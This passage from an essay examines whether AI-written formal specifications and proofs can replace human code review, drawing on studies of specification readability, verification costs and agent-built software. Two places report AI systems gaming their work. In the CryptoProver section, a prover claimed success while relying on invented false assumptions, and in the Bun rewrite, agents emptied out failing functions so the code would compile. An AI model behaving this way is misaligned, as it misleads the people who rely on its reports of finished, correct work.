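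Other mistakes appear in the specification but not in the code. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 tasks with exactly one correct output per input for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification. It wrote correct Python code for 153 of them, or 82%. Running that code against the specifications would reveal many that were too strong, because they would reject correct outputs, but it would not reveal those that were too weak, because a weak specification accepts correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

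Outside information can expose mistakes that the specification and code share. Lahiri's tool rejected GPT-4's contract for removing duplicates because the contract contradicted the test cases that came with the task. In a new project, someone who knows what the program is for has to supply the test cases, or at least confirm the ones an AI proposes.

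## Is writing a specification less work than reviewing the code?

Suppose that writing and validating a specification takes *S* hours, updating it for each new version of the program takes *s* hours, and reviewing one version of the code takes *R* hours. Over *n* versions, a team would spend *S* + *ns* hours on the specification or *nR* hours on review. The two totals are equal when

*n* = *S* / (*R* − *s*).

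In an invented example, a specification takes 40 hours to write and 1 hour to update for each version of the code, while reviewing each version takes 6 hours. Both approaches take 48 hours over 8 versions, and the specification saves time after that. If an update takes as long as a review, the specification never saves time.

| Change to the invented figures | Versions to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
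| An AI drafts the specification, so *S* falls to 10 | 2 |
| The requirements keep changing, so *s* rises to 5 | 40 |
| Reviewers only skim the code, so *R* falls to 2 | 40 |

The model leaves out the time spent dealing with mistakes. If the faults that get past review take the team 4 hours more per version than the faults that get past the specification, the team breaks even on the specification by the fifth version. The model also leaves out skill. Few programmers can write formal specifications, and if an hour of their time costs twice as much as a reviewer's, the break-even point rises from 8 versions to 20. Finally, it leaves out the work of producing the proof and any other reasons people need to read the code.

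### Do specifications grow as long as programs?

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that formal verification would not work for real software. Mathematicians, they argued, come to trust a proof because other people read it, discuss it and use it in their own work, but nobody would do that for a long, tedious proof about a program. They also argued that specifications of real systems would grow as long and intricate as the programs themselves, and that every change to a program would require more verification.

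Proof checkers can check the proofs, but people still have to read the specification, so its length matters. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published figures for their verified kernel, seL4, and Xavier Leroy published figures for his verified C compiler, CompCert.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of specification | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | 4,900 | 200,000 |
| CompCert | About 5,900 | About 4,200 | About 32,000 |

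Both specifications are shorter than the code, at 56% and 71% of its length, but reading them is still not a small job. Line counts are only a rough guide to effort, because a line of logic can take longer to get right than a line of code. Most of what these teams wrote was proof. Erfan and colleagues put the effort for seL4 at 11 person-years. Kleppmann's figure was 20, including about nine that the team spent on general tools and libraries.

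In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) counted 1,211 lines of annotations and 2,505 lines of code and tests in 110 short Dafny programs, or about one line of annotation for every two of code and tests. Programs that apply an operation to each element of a list needed about one line of annotation for every four of code, while mathematical programs needed more annotation than code.

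Only some of these lines state what the program must do. The binary search in the collection has nine lines of annotations. Five make up the contract, including a two-line definition of "sorted". The other four, two loop invariants and two hints for the verifier, can be left to an AI. For this program, a person would be responsible for five lines of specification alongside 23 lines of code and tests.

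The objection is stronger for software with many special cases. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM that favours formal methods, concedes much of the objection. It calls specifications the Achilles' heel of formal verification because they are often ambiguous or wrong and keep changing. It also describes writing them as largely a social process among people with different interests, much as De Millo and his co-authors described mathematics.

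The piece proposes sharing the work of specifying the few components that many programs depend on, such as operating-system kernels, databases and cryptographic libraries. It estimates that a community effort of 100 to 120 person-years could produce 8 to 10 reusable specifications. That is 10 to 15 person-years each, far too much for one program but perhaps reasonable for something that thousands of programs use. In the break-even model, if a specification serves *m* programs, each program's share of the work is only *S*/*m*. Sharing helps little with a company's own billing rules, which nobody else will reuse.

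### Getting an AI to draft the specification

Faria and colleagues removed all the annotations from their 110 programs and asked AI models to restore them, given the code, a prose description and some tests. Together, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 produced annotations that Dafny accepted for 98.2% of the programs, with up to eight attempts. For 106 of the 110 programs, the generated preconditions and postconditions were logically equivalent to the ones experts had written.

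In the other four, the AI's contract matched the code but not the description. For example, under one description the code could return any position where a value occurs. The code returned the first, so the AI's contract required the first. An AI that writes a specification from finished code may record what the code does, including its mistakes. When a specification replaces review, the AI would have to work from the description and tests alone, which is harder.

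The researchers also built their method into a code editor and tested it with seven master's students who had been learning Dafny for six weeks. Each student did three tasks with the tool and three without, with 15 minutes per task. One task was to specify and verify a selection sort.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 85.7% | 42.1% |
| Average time | 6.2 minutes | 11.1 minutes |

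Seven students are too few to estimate the size of the benefit for anyone else. The percentages are 18 of 21 tasks with the tool and 8 of 19 without, so two of the unaided tasks seem to be missing from the count. The tasks also came with working code and with tests that only a correct specification would pass, so somebody had already decided what each program should do. No student reviewed code instead, so the study shows that AI can lower *S* for beginners, but not whether *S* is then less than the work of reviewing code.

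### How much does the proof cost?

Proofs used to take most of the work. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook et al.) cites a survey of 32 verified systems in real use. Even the largest had at most a few hundred thousand lines of code and took teams of specialists several person-years.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI system, CryptoProver, verified Curve25519-dalek, a library that the Signal messaging app uses for some of its cryptographic arithmetic. The work took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in AI model fees. In November 2026, Inc. Russia described the result more broadly, reporting that an AI tool had verified Signal's protocol in half a day for under $500, a job that had taken three people five months.

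People had written the most important part of the specification beforehand. They supplied the contracts for the library's public functions, the definitions used in those contracts, and a collection of mathematical facts and assumptions. They also chose the order in which the AI worked on the modules. The AI wrote the contracts for internal steps and all the proofs connecting them. A poor internal contract could not weaken the overall claim, because Verus still had to verify the public contracts.

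Sun and colleagues say the two durations are not directly comparable. The five months for the earlier project are calendar time, not hours worked. According to Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying*, that project produced formal specifications as well as proofs, whereas CryptoProver did not have to write the public specifications. Sun and colleagues expect a large saving in human effort but did not measure it. Two of them also work for &Truth, a startup that sells automated verification.

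The 11.4 hours also exclude the work of making the system trustworthy. Running an early version cost $1,452, and it reported that it had proved 97.1% of the library. The researchers audited the result and found that 11 of the proofs relied on assumptions the AI had invented, 10 of them false, and that another 5 had broken proofs elsewhere. The instructions had forbidden both, so the researchers wrote automatic checks to enforce them. When they gave the same model the same task without their system, the run cost $1,117 and the model reported that it had finished, but seven errors remained.

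A team could reuse those checks on other libraries. CryptoProver later verified an implementation of ChaCha20, an encryption method, in 15 minutes for $4.14. People had again written the specification, this time from a published internet standard. A proof this cheap hardly affects the break-even point, at least for code with a precise public description.

A separate project at Google DeepMind came closer to verifying Signal's protocol. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that researchers and AI agents spent four weeks proving security properties of the compiled code. People worked with several models to turn the security goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed every statement. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports about 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning behind the protocol and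 5.3 million for the compiled code. The agents flagged 1% of the codebase for people to check. If that means 1% of the Lean, it is about 65,000 lines, more than seven times the length of the seL4 kernel.

People spent their time in a similar way in other projects. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), two researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. Most of their prompts were short requests to finish a particular proof. In the long ones, they told the agent which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, says that no person reviewed any of the proofs in his five-week project, which let him focus on statements and designs.

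AI agents took four weeks, under one researcher's guidance, to write the code, specifications and proofs for *SafeJIT* (2026), a verified engine that compiles programs as they run. *S* would be very small here if it counted only writing time, but it also includes validation. Klein and June Andronick, who now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia's report that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security.

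Updates can also take a lot of work. Inc. Russia reports that Apple verified a cryptographic library and now has to change it cautiously because each audit takes so long. AI may shorten this work, as it did when Ochem's old SPARK proof stopped verifying. If a change only makes the code faster, the contract stays the same and *s* is close to zero. A new feature usually needs a new or revised contract.

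### How much code do people still review?

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged *pull requests* (proposed changes to the code). They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

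| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. Many of the lost reviews may have found little, or the faults may not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss some defects and do not show whether the code has become harder to maintain.

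These results complicate the case for specifications, because if a team already approves most changes without comment, *R* is small and a specification saves little time. Its main benefit would be catching faults that the team now misses, which nobody in this study counted. The extra pull requests also contained proportionally more features and bug fixes than before, and features are the changes most likely to raise *s*.

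Open-source projects show a smaller difference. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in more than 2,000 repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor.

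Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. The typical developer spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-written code became common also said how their experience had changed:

| Experience | More often now | Less often now |
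|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |

These are developers' impressions, not counts of the faults they missed. Most who used AI to help with reviews said it made them better and faster, but using it was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. Newman and colleagues suggest that those with the most to review may be the most likely to turn to AI.

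### Review as shared understanding

People also review code to learn how it works and to agree on how it should work. *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, a post by ezyang, a developer of the machine-learning library PyTorch, argues that this should become the main purpose of review within a team. For example, AI models often add checks for situations that can't occur in a particular system. A reviewer who only wanted to remove these checks could ask an AI to do it. The reviewer comments because the code's author saw nothing wrong with the checks, which may mean the author doesn't know what the rest of the system guarantees.

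A program verifier would not reveal that misunderstanding. An unnecessary check never changes the result, so the code meets its contract with or without it. The author may make a more serious mistake later, when changing the contract or working on a part of the system that has no contract.

One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product" and was reluctant to fully automate it for that reason. In the survey, 62% agreed that review now feels less like an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Respondents were more divided on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing, a difference that is not statistically significant.

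Some of this discussion could move to the specification. In the same survey, 71% said their reviews now focus more on matters such as design and intent, and a written contract gives people something precise to discuss. One interviewee wants his team to care more about the design document than the code. But a contract usually leaves out how the code is organised and why one method was chosen over another, and a team needs to know both to repair or extend the code.

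The break-even model can include this by counting only the review hours that a specification would save. Suppose people still spend 4 of the original 6 hours reading the code to understand it. The specification then saves 2 hours per version and takes 1 to update, so the team breaks even after 40 versions instead of 8. If they still spend 5 hours reading, updating the specification takes the one hour it saves, and the only reason to write it would be to catch faults that reviewers miss.

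## Can people tell whether a specification says what they mean?

A specification can replace code review only if people notice when the specification is wrong. *Asking the Right Question* claims that comparing a formal statement with the intended one is "dramatically cheaper" than checking a proof, but it cites no experiment, and few such experiments exist. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as understandable to people, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

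### Always, eventually and until

The main experiments use temporal logic. Its formulas describe a *trace*, which is a sequence of states, such as whether a light is on or off at each second. Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines "and", "or", "not" and "implies" with four operators:

| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| always *x* | *x* is true now and in every later state |
| eventually *x* | *x* is true now or in at least one later state |
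| next *x* | *x* is true in the next state |
| *x* until *y* | *y* is true now or later, and *x* is true in every state before that |

In temporal logic, "always (pickup → eventually delivery)" means that after every pickup, a delivery eventually happens. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measurements and time limits, as in "between seconds 10 and 20, the speed always stays below 5".

### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

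Siu, Leahy and Mann work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They showed 62 adults STL rules for the blue team in a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, blue has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never move. Each participant judged 30 of 60 cases, each with a starting position and a rule that blue's plans would follow. There were three possible answers:

- every plan that follows the rule wins;
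- no plan can follow the rule;
- some plans that follow the rule lose.

Suppose a rule requires blue to be at the flag eventually and at home eventually. Blue could start at home, walk to the flag and stay there. That plan follows the rule but loses, so the rule is too weak. A better rule is "eventually (at the flag and eventually at home)", which requires blue to come home after reaching the flag.

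On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would get about 10 right. Half of the 60 rules did guarantee a win, so approving every rule without reading it would get about 15 right, more than the average participant. A participant who rejected a bad rule for the wrong reason got no credit, so the share of correct decisions to approve or reject may have been higher than 45%, though guessing between those two options would get half right.

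The participants tended to approve rules, so they judged most of the good ones correctly and most of the ones that allowed a loss incorrectly. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, although a rule is safe only if every plan that follows it wins. Someone writing a specification who made this mistake would approve specifications that are too weak.

Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with higher scores (0.28). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were very confident in their answers, but not significantly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

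Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the only problem. Rule length made no significant difference either, although all the rules were short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

Siu and colleagues do not claim that people would do equally badly when checking real robots. The task was new to everyone, and a wrong answer cost a participant less than a dollar. Most participants also had little or no background in formal methods, so the average is weak evidence of how well a programmer who reads contracts every day would do.

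### What trained readers get wrong

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested people who had studied or used LTL by asking them to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

| Participants | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

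These results give some support to the idea that an AI should write the specification and a person should read it. But reading errors add up, so a reader who misreads 15% of formulas has only a 20% chance of reading ten of them correctly, if the errors are independent. People may misread ordinary formulas less often, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had tripped up 90 earlier students. Participants also worked without tools that could have shown them some of their mistakes.

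Many of the mistakes came from a few misunderstandings. "Red until green" requires green to come on eventually, but half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought green might never come on. Others thought that red had to go off when green came on, which the formula does not require. Some readers also assumed an "always" that was not there. They took "red → next next next red" to apply every time the light is red, but it applies only to the first state.

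Researchers as well as students made the following mistake when writing a formula. The light should be on in exactly one state, and they wrote:

eventually (red and next always not red).

The formula is also true of a light that goes on, off, on again and then off forever, because "eventually" can refer to the second time the light is on. The formula is therefore too weak, but it looks right to anyone who assumes that "eventually" refers to the first time.

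A language can prevent some of these errors. Alloy, a modelling tool, used "after" to mean "next", so students wrote "red after (not red)", as they would in English. Alloy accepted this but treated the space before "after" as "and". When Greenman and colleagues reported the problem, the board that oversees Alloy agreed to make such formulas errors.

Older studies used Z, a specification notation based on set theory. According to Siu and colleagues, students taking a course on specification interpreted Z's symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. They did best at recognising symbols, which takes the least reasoning.

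In the 1990s, Vinter and colleagues found that even computer scientists trained in Z often relied on habits from everyday language. When a specification mentioned familiar things, they reasoned from what they knew about those things instead of from the text. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the kind of training did.

Careful experts can find errors by reading. For *AuXSpec* (2026), an author with Lean experience compared 300 Lean problems, each containing a specification and an implementation, with their prose descriptions, without help from an AI. The review found errors in 21 problems, and an attempt to prove the programs correct revealed one more. Nobody knows how many errors both methods missed. The review was more careful than an ordinary reading, because the reviewer had a list of questions for each part and had to support every reported error with a test case.

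### Is code any easier to judge?

In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), 15 people judged short Python functions written by GPT-3.5. In one part of the study, participants saw a description and five programs, only one of them correct. They had up to 15 minutes to pick the correct one or say that there was none, and they could run the code. They were right 40% of the time, compared with about 17% for a random choice among the six answers.

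Three people failed one of the tasks this way, and each picked a different wrong program. One had not run any of the programs, and the other two had written tests that did not reveal the bug.

This 40% is not comparable with the 45% in the capture-the-flag experiment, because the people, the tasks and the number of possible answers all differed. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of people reading a contract and people reading the code in Dafny, Verus or Lean. The seven students in the Dafny study by Faria and colleagues wrote specifications but did not have to judge whether a finished one was right.

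There is a precedent for such a comparison. Snook and Harrison (2004), in *Experimental comparison of the comprehensibility of a Z specification and its implementation*, compared a specification in Z with the Java program that implemented it. A new experiment would also have to test whether people notice what is missing, and it could work like this:

1. Participants learn what a program should do from a description and a conversation with its intended user.
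2. They see either a contract or a program, and half of each contain a mistake. If the task is to find the shared elements of two lists, the faulty contract allows the result to leave some out, and the faulty program does leave some out.
3. They approve or reject what they see. If they reject it, they have to give an input for which it goes wrong, so that a lucky guess does not count.
4. Each participant judges contracts for some tasks and programs for others.

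The researchers would compare how often people approved faulty contracts and faulty programs, how often they rejected correct ones, and how long they took. They should include long programs with short contracts, since reading the contract should save the most work there. They would also need participants with experience of contracts, because most programmers have far more practice reading code. At the usual statistical thresholds, distinguishing a success rate of 70% from one of 80% takes about 300 independent judgements of each kind, whereas the study by Fakhoury and colleagues had 15.

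### Asking about examples instead

People may find it easier to judge a single example than a general statement. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, built TiCoder on this idea. It works in five steps:

1. The user describes a function in prose, and a language model writes many candidate programs and tests. Each test pairs an input with a proposed output.
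2. TiCoder runs every program on every test and picks the test that divides the programs most evenly.
3. It asks the user whether the proposed output is right.
4. If the user says yes, TiCoder discards the programs that give a different output. If the user says no, it discards those that give the proposed one.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 a few times, then shows the user the approved tests and the remaining programs.

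The user can also answer "undefined" when an input has no right output, such as −4 for a function that takes square roots of positive numbers. TiCoder then keeps all the programs.

To choose a test, TiCoder divides the size of the smaller group of programs by the size of the larger. This score is 1 when the groups are the same size and 0 when all the programs agree. The table adapts an example in which the function should accept only text made of two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. Program C is correct.

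| Proposed test | Program A | Program B | Program C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept "Aa_bb" | Passes | Fails | Fails | 1/2 |
| Accept "aa_bb_cc" | Passes | Passes | Fails | 1/2 |
| Accept "aa_bb" | Passes | Passes | Passes | 0 |

If the user answers no to TiCoder's question about "aa_bb_cc", only Program C remains. A question about "aa_bb" would be pointless, because no answer would distinguish between the three programs. If every answer removed half the remaining programs, seven answers would reduce 100 programs to one.

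The 15 people in the study each did three tasks, one by reading the code alone and two with TiCoder. In one version of TiCoder, users answered yes-or-no questions, and in the other they supplied the right output.

| | Code alone | Yes-or-no questions | User supplies output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

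The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not. Both versions significantly reduced mental load.

Each figure for correctness in this study rests on only 15 judgements. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but nine of the 15 worked in academia. The researchers also chose tasks for which the tests would expose one or two of the wrong programs, and they always included a correct program. Participants who answered the questions correctly therefore had only three or four programs left to judge, which accounts for part of the improvement.

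Users can also answer incorrectly. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. For [1,2,4,6], everyone shown the correct output, 0, approved it, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves gave 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. A single wrong answer discards every correct program. If a user answers each question correctly 95% of the time, a correct program has only a 77% chance of surviving five questions, so users need to be able to skip a question.

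Fakhoury and colleagues also simulated a user who never makes mistakes. On a set of 427 Python tasks, one version of GPT-4 wrote a correct program on the first attempt 67% of the time. TiCoder's top-ranked program was correct for 82% of tasks after one yes-or-no question and 84% after five. More questions could not have raised this above 87%, because on the other tasks none of the model's 100 programs was correct.

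The same method can be used to choose between specifications. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a system that finds an LTL formula without showing the user any formulas. In the paper's example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. Two candidate formulas require a delivery after every pickup, but only one forbids a second pickup in between. The system asks whether "pickup, pickup, delivery" is acceptable, and when the user says no, it discards the formula that allows this sequence. The system found the right formula for this example after 16 such answers and one hint about what was missing.

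The system found the right formula for all 36 targets when it compared all the candidates. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 more answers from the user when any sequence of events was possible. The user was simulated and made no mistakes, so the experiment does not show how well people would do. The system is guaranteed to succeed only if the right formula is among those it considers.

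### Making a specification easier to check

An AI can translate a specification back into prose. Lahiri calls such explanations largely unexplored. A simple version, which replaced each symbol with English words, did not improve accuracy in the capture-the-flag experiment. A freer translation might be easier to understand, but it could also hide an error in the specification. For example, an AI might describe the contract for shared elements, which an empty list always satisfies, as "returns the elements found in both lists, without repeats". That is what the user wanted, but the contract doesn't require it.

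Clover tests such translations by having an AI rebuild the contract from the prose. *AfterVibe* (2026) applies a similar test to vibe coding. It writes a prose specification from the user's conversation with the AI, and accepts the specification if an AI can use it to write code that behaves like the original code. Passing this test shows that the prose matches the code, but both may differ from what the user wanted.

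The gap in the shared-elements contract would be easier to see if a tool showed the user an empty list that the contract accepts. STL Debugger similarly shows behaviours that satisfy a temporal logic formula, sometimes as animations. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), researchers used it while writing formulas for dangerous traffic situations. They found it useful even though they had backgrounds in logic, but this is their impression, not an experimental result.

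Siu and colleagues also recommend pairing specifications with examples. They suggest asking people to pick the right specification from several, rather than asking whether a single one is right, because people tend to approve whatever they are shown. Diagrams may also help. In *Experimental Comparison of the Comprehensibility of a UML-based Formal Specification*, Razali, Snook and colleagues tested 41 students, who understood a formal specification faster when it combined diagrams with text than when it was text alone.

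Libraries of approved definitions reduce how much people have to read. A specifier who knows Lean's `Perm` or Dafny's `multiset` does not have to check a new definition of "rearrangement" in every contract. Researchers have collected temporal logic templates for common requirements, which could spare specifiers from writing formulas like the faulty one for a light that comes on once. But a reader still has to understand exactly what each definition covers and check that the contract uses the approved definition, not another with the same name.

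## For which software can correctness be written down in advance?

How much a specifier has to write depends on what already exists. An old version of a program can show what the new one should do, a published standard may describe a file format, and a few equations may define a data structure. Some rules, such as "never use memory after freeing it", apply to almost any program. A new product may start with only an idea. Most large programs combine several of these cases.

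### Software that already exists

Jarred Sumner wrote Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Many of Bun's bugs came from freeing memory too early, twice or never, and Rust prevents most such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an estimate that three engineers would need about a year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. In May 2026, AI agents did it in 11 days, with about 64 running at once at the peak, for around $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices.

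Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, which Bun itself runs, so they also worked on the Rust version. On Linux, the suite made nearly 1.4 million checks across 60,624 tests. The agents could also compare the new code with the old. For each file, one agent translated the code, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. Sumner merged the new version once it passed the whole suite on all six platforms.

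Even with the tests, he had plenty to do. He spent about three hours working out with the AI how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and he tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. When he told the agents to get everything to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, so he had to change their instructions. Before merging, he checked that the tests were really running and read much of the Rust code alongside the Zig.

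The new version still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one place, Bun checked a condition by calling a function that also added a file to the list of files to reload. Zig's `assert` always runs the call, but Rust's `debug_assert!` omits it from the version that users download. Live reloading therefore broke in some projects, although it worked in the developers' debug version.

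At least one test was too strong. It required Bun to report an error when a configuration file contained 25,000 nested tables, because the Zig version ran out of the memory set aside for nested function calls when reading such a file. The Rust version needed less of that memory and could read the file, so it failed the test.

Old code doesn't always show what its author intended. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) describes a C program that adds two numbers whose sum may be too large for their type. The developer may have known that the sum would never get that large, or may have relied on one compiler's habit of wrapping such sums round to zero. The code is the same either way, so nobody can translate it exactly without knowing which the developer meant.

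Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and most of this is his own account. However, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which suggests that the new version is in wide use. A commenter in the Zig forum discussion *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* objects that the project is unfinished, because the code is not yet idiomatic Rust and will take more work to clean up. Sumner wanted the Rust to resemble the Zig so that his team could maintain it, and no test could show whether that was the right choice.

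Developers can also test a new program with tests written for older programs of the same kind. C compilers have large public test suites, and *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini used them to direct the 16 agents that wrote Anthropic's C compiler in early 2026. He put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment, because faulty tests would lead the agents to solve the wrong problem.

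The test suites were less helpful when the agents tried to compile Linux, because it was one huge task and every agent ran into the same bug. Carlini therefore randomly chose most of the files to compile with GCC, an established compiler, and used the new compiler for the rest. If the resulting system worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly, and if not, he could narrow down the fault by compiling more of those files with GCC. The agents could then work on different bugs at the same time.

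The finished compiler could build Linux and passed 99% of the tests in most suites. But the programs it produced were less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations switched off, and new features often broke old ones. Regehr (2026), a compiler researcher, reports that it mistranslated 14 of 101 random programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by YARPGen.

Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, counts 34 such bugs that remained after the compiler passed GCC's own tests. He argues that the agents would have removed them if Carlini had also tested with the two generators.

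### A published standard

Internet standards describe data formats in prose and diagrams. From these descriptions, programmers write parsers, which read incoming data and reject anything malformed. Attackers can exploit mistakes in this code. In 2019, developers fixed a memory error in Linux's parser for TCP, a basic internet protocol, after nearly 20 years of use.

With Microsoft's 3DGen, an AI reads the standard and describes the format in a small language called 3D. A description of the header of a UDP message might look like this:

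```
entrypoint typedef struct _UDP_HEADER {
  UINT16BE SourcePort;
  UINT16BE DestinationPort;
  UINT16BE Length { Length >= 8 };
  UINT16BE Checksum;
} UDP_HEADER;
```

`UINT16BE` is a 16-bit number with its most significant byte first. The condition on `Length` is needed because the header alone takes eight bytes. A tool called EverParse turns the description into C code, with a proof that the code accepts exactly the messages described and has no memory errors.

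In *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024), the AI's 7-line description of UDP produced 158 lines of C code. A person has much less to read, but a mistake in those few lines ends up in the verified parser. If the AI wrote `UINT16` instead of `UINT16BE`, the parser would read port 80 as port 20,480, and the proof would still be valid.

To find such mistakes, 3DGen uses a solver to produce messages that the description accepts and others that it rejects. Wireshark, a popular program for inspecting network traffic, then checks whether each message is valid, and the AI revises its description if Wireshark's result differs from the description's. When several descriptions pass every test, the solver can look for a message that one accepts and another rejects, or prove that there is none.

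Fakhoury and colleagues ran 3DGen five times on each of 20 formats, using GPT-4. For nine formats, at least one description agreed with Wireshark on every test. For the other 11, they found that Wireshark accepted messages that broke the standard. For example, the standard for GRE, a way of wrapping one network message inside another, requires version number 0, but Wireshark accepts other numbers, probably because a variant of GRE uses version 1. After two of the researchers corrected the test labels by hand, 3DGen had a passing description for all 20 formats.

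For seven of the formats, EverParse's developers had already written descriptions themselves:

| Result of the comparison | Formats |
|---|---|
| The AI's description was equivalent to the experts' | 2 |
| The experts had made a mistake | 3 |
| The AI's description was too weak | 2 |

The two weak descriptions had passed every test. In both cases, the tests didn't include a message that broke the missing rule.

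A newer model than GPT-4 would probably need fewer attempts, but its code would still have to match either the written standard or the programs people actually use. A firewall might need to follow the standard strictly, while a tool for diagnosing faults should accept malformed messages so that people can inspect them.

### A short mathematical statement

Some programs do a job that a few equations can define. A *map* stores values under keys, as a phone book stores numbers under names. Let put(*m*, *k*, *v*) be the map *m* after someone stores the value *v* under the key *k*. Then

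get(put(*m*, *k*, *v*), *k*) = *v*, and

get(put(*m*, *k*, *v*), *j*) = get(*m*, *j*) for every other key *j*.

Looking up a key in a map returns the value last stored under it, and storing a value under one key doesn't change the values under other keys. If an empty map returns nothing for any key, these rules determine the result of every lookup. They don't restrict how the map arranges its data, so the AI can choose a fast method. Lahiri reports that VeriStruct, an AI system that uses Verus, verified nearly all the functions in 11 data-structure modules, including hash maps and linked lists.

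EverParse's developers proved a similar pair of statements for every format built from their components. To *serialize* a value is to turn it into bytes, and parsing turns the bytes back into a value:

parse(serialize(*v*)) = *v*, and

if parse(*b*) = *v*, then serialize(*v*) = *b*.

The top line means that no information is lost, as in the theorem about zlib. The other line means that each value has only one valid encoding, so an attacker can't change a message's bytes without changing its meaning. Neither line specifies the format, so a parser that read port numbers backwards would satisfy both if the serializer also wrote them backwards.

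A compiler is correct if the compiled program behaves as the source program should. This statement is short, but it depends on a definition of the whole source language, which is one reason CompCert's specification is so long.

The essay *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* accepts that such definitions are hard to get right in isolation, but argues that a proof about a whole application would expose any mistake that matters. A failed proof of a caller can expose a weak internal contract in the same way.

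In cryptography, mathematics can define exactly what an encryption function should return, which made the arithmetic in Signal's library a good task for an AI prover. Secrecy is harder to define, because it depends on what an attacker can see and do. A function that always returns the right output can still reveal a key through how long it takes to run, so specialists have to decide which attacks the specification should cover.

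### Rules that apply to many programs

A partial specification can leave out the program's purpose and require only that the program never crash, never misuse memory or never let strangers read private files. Such rules take little work per program because each one applies to many programs, as the safety policies in proof-carrying code do.

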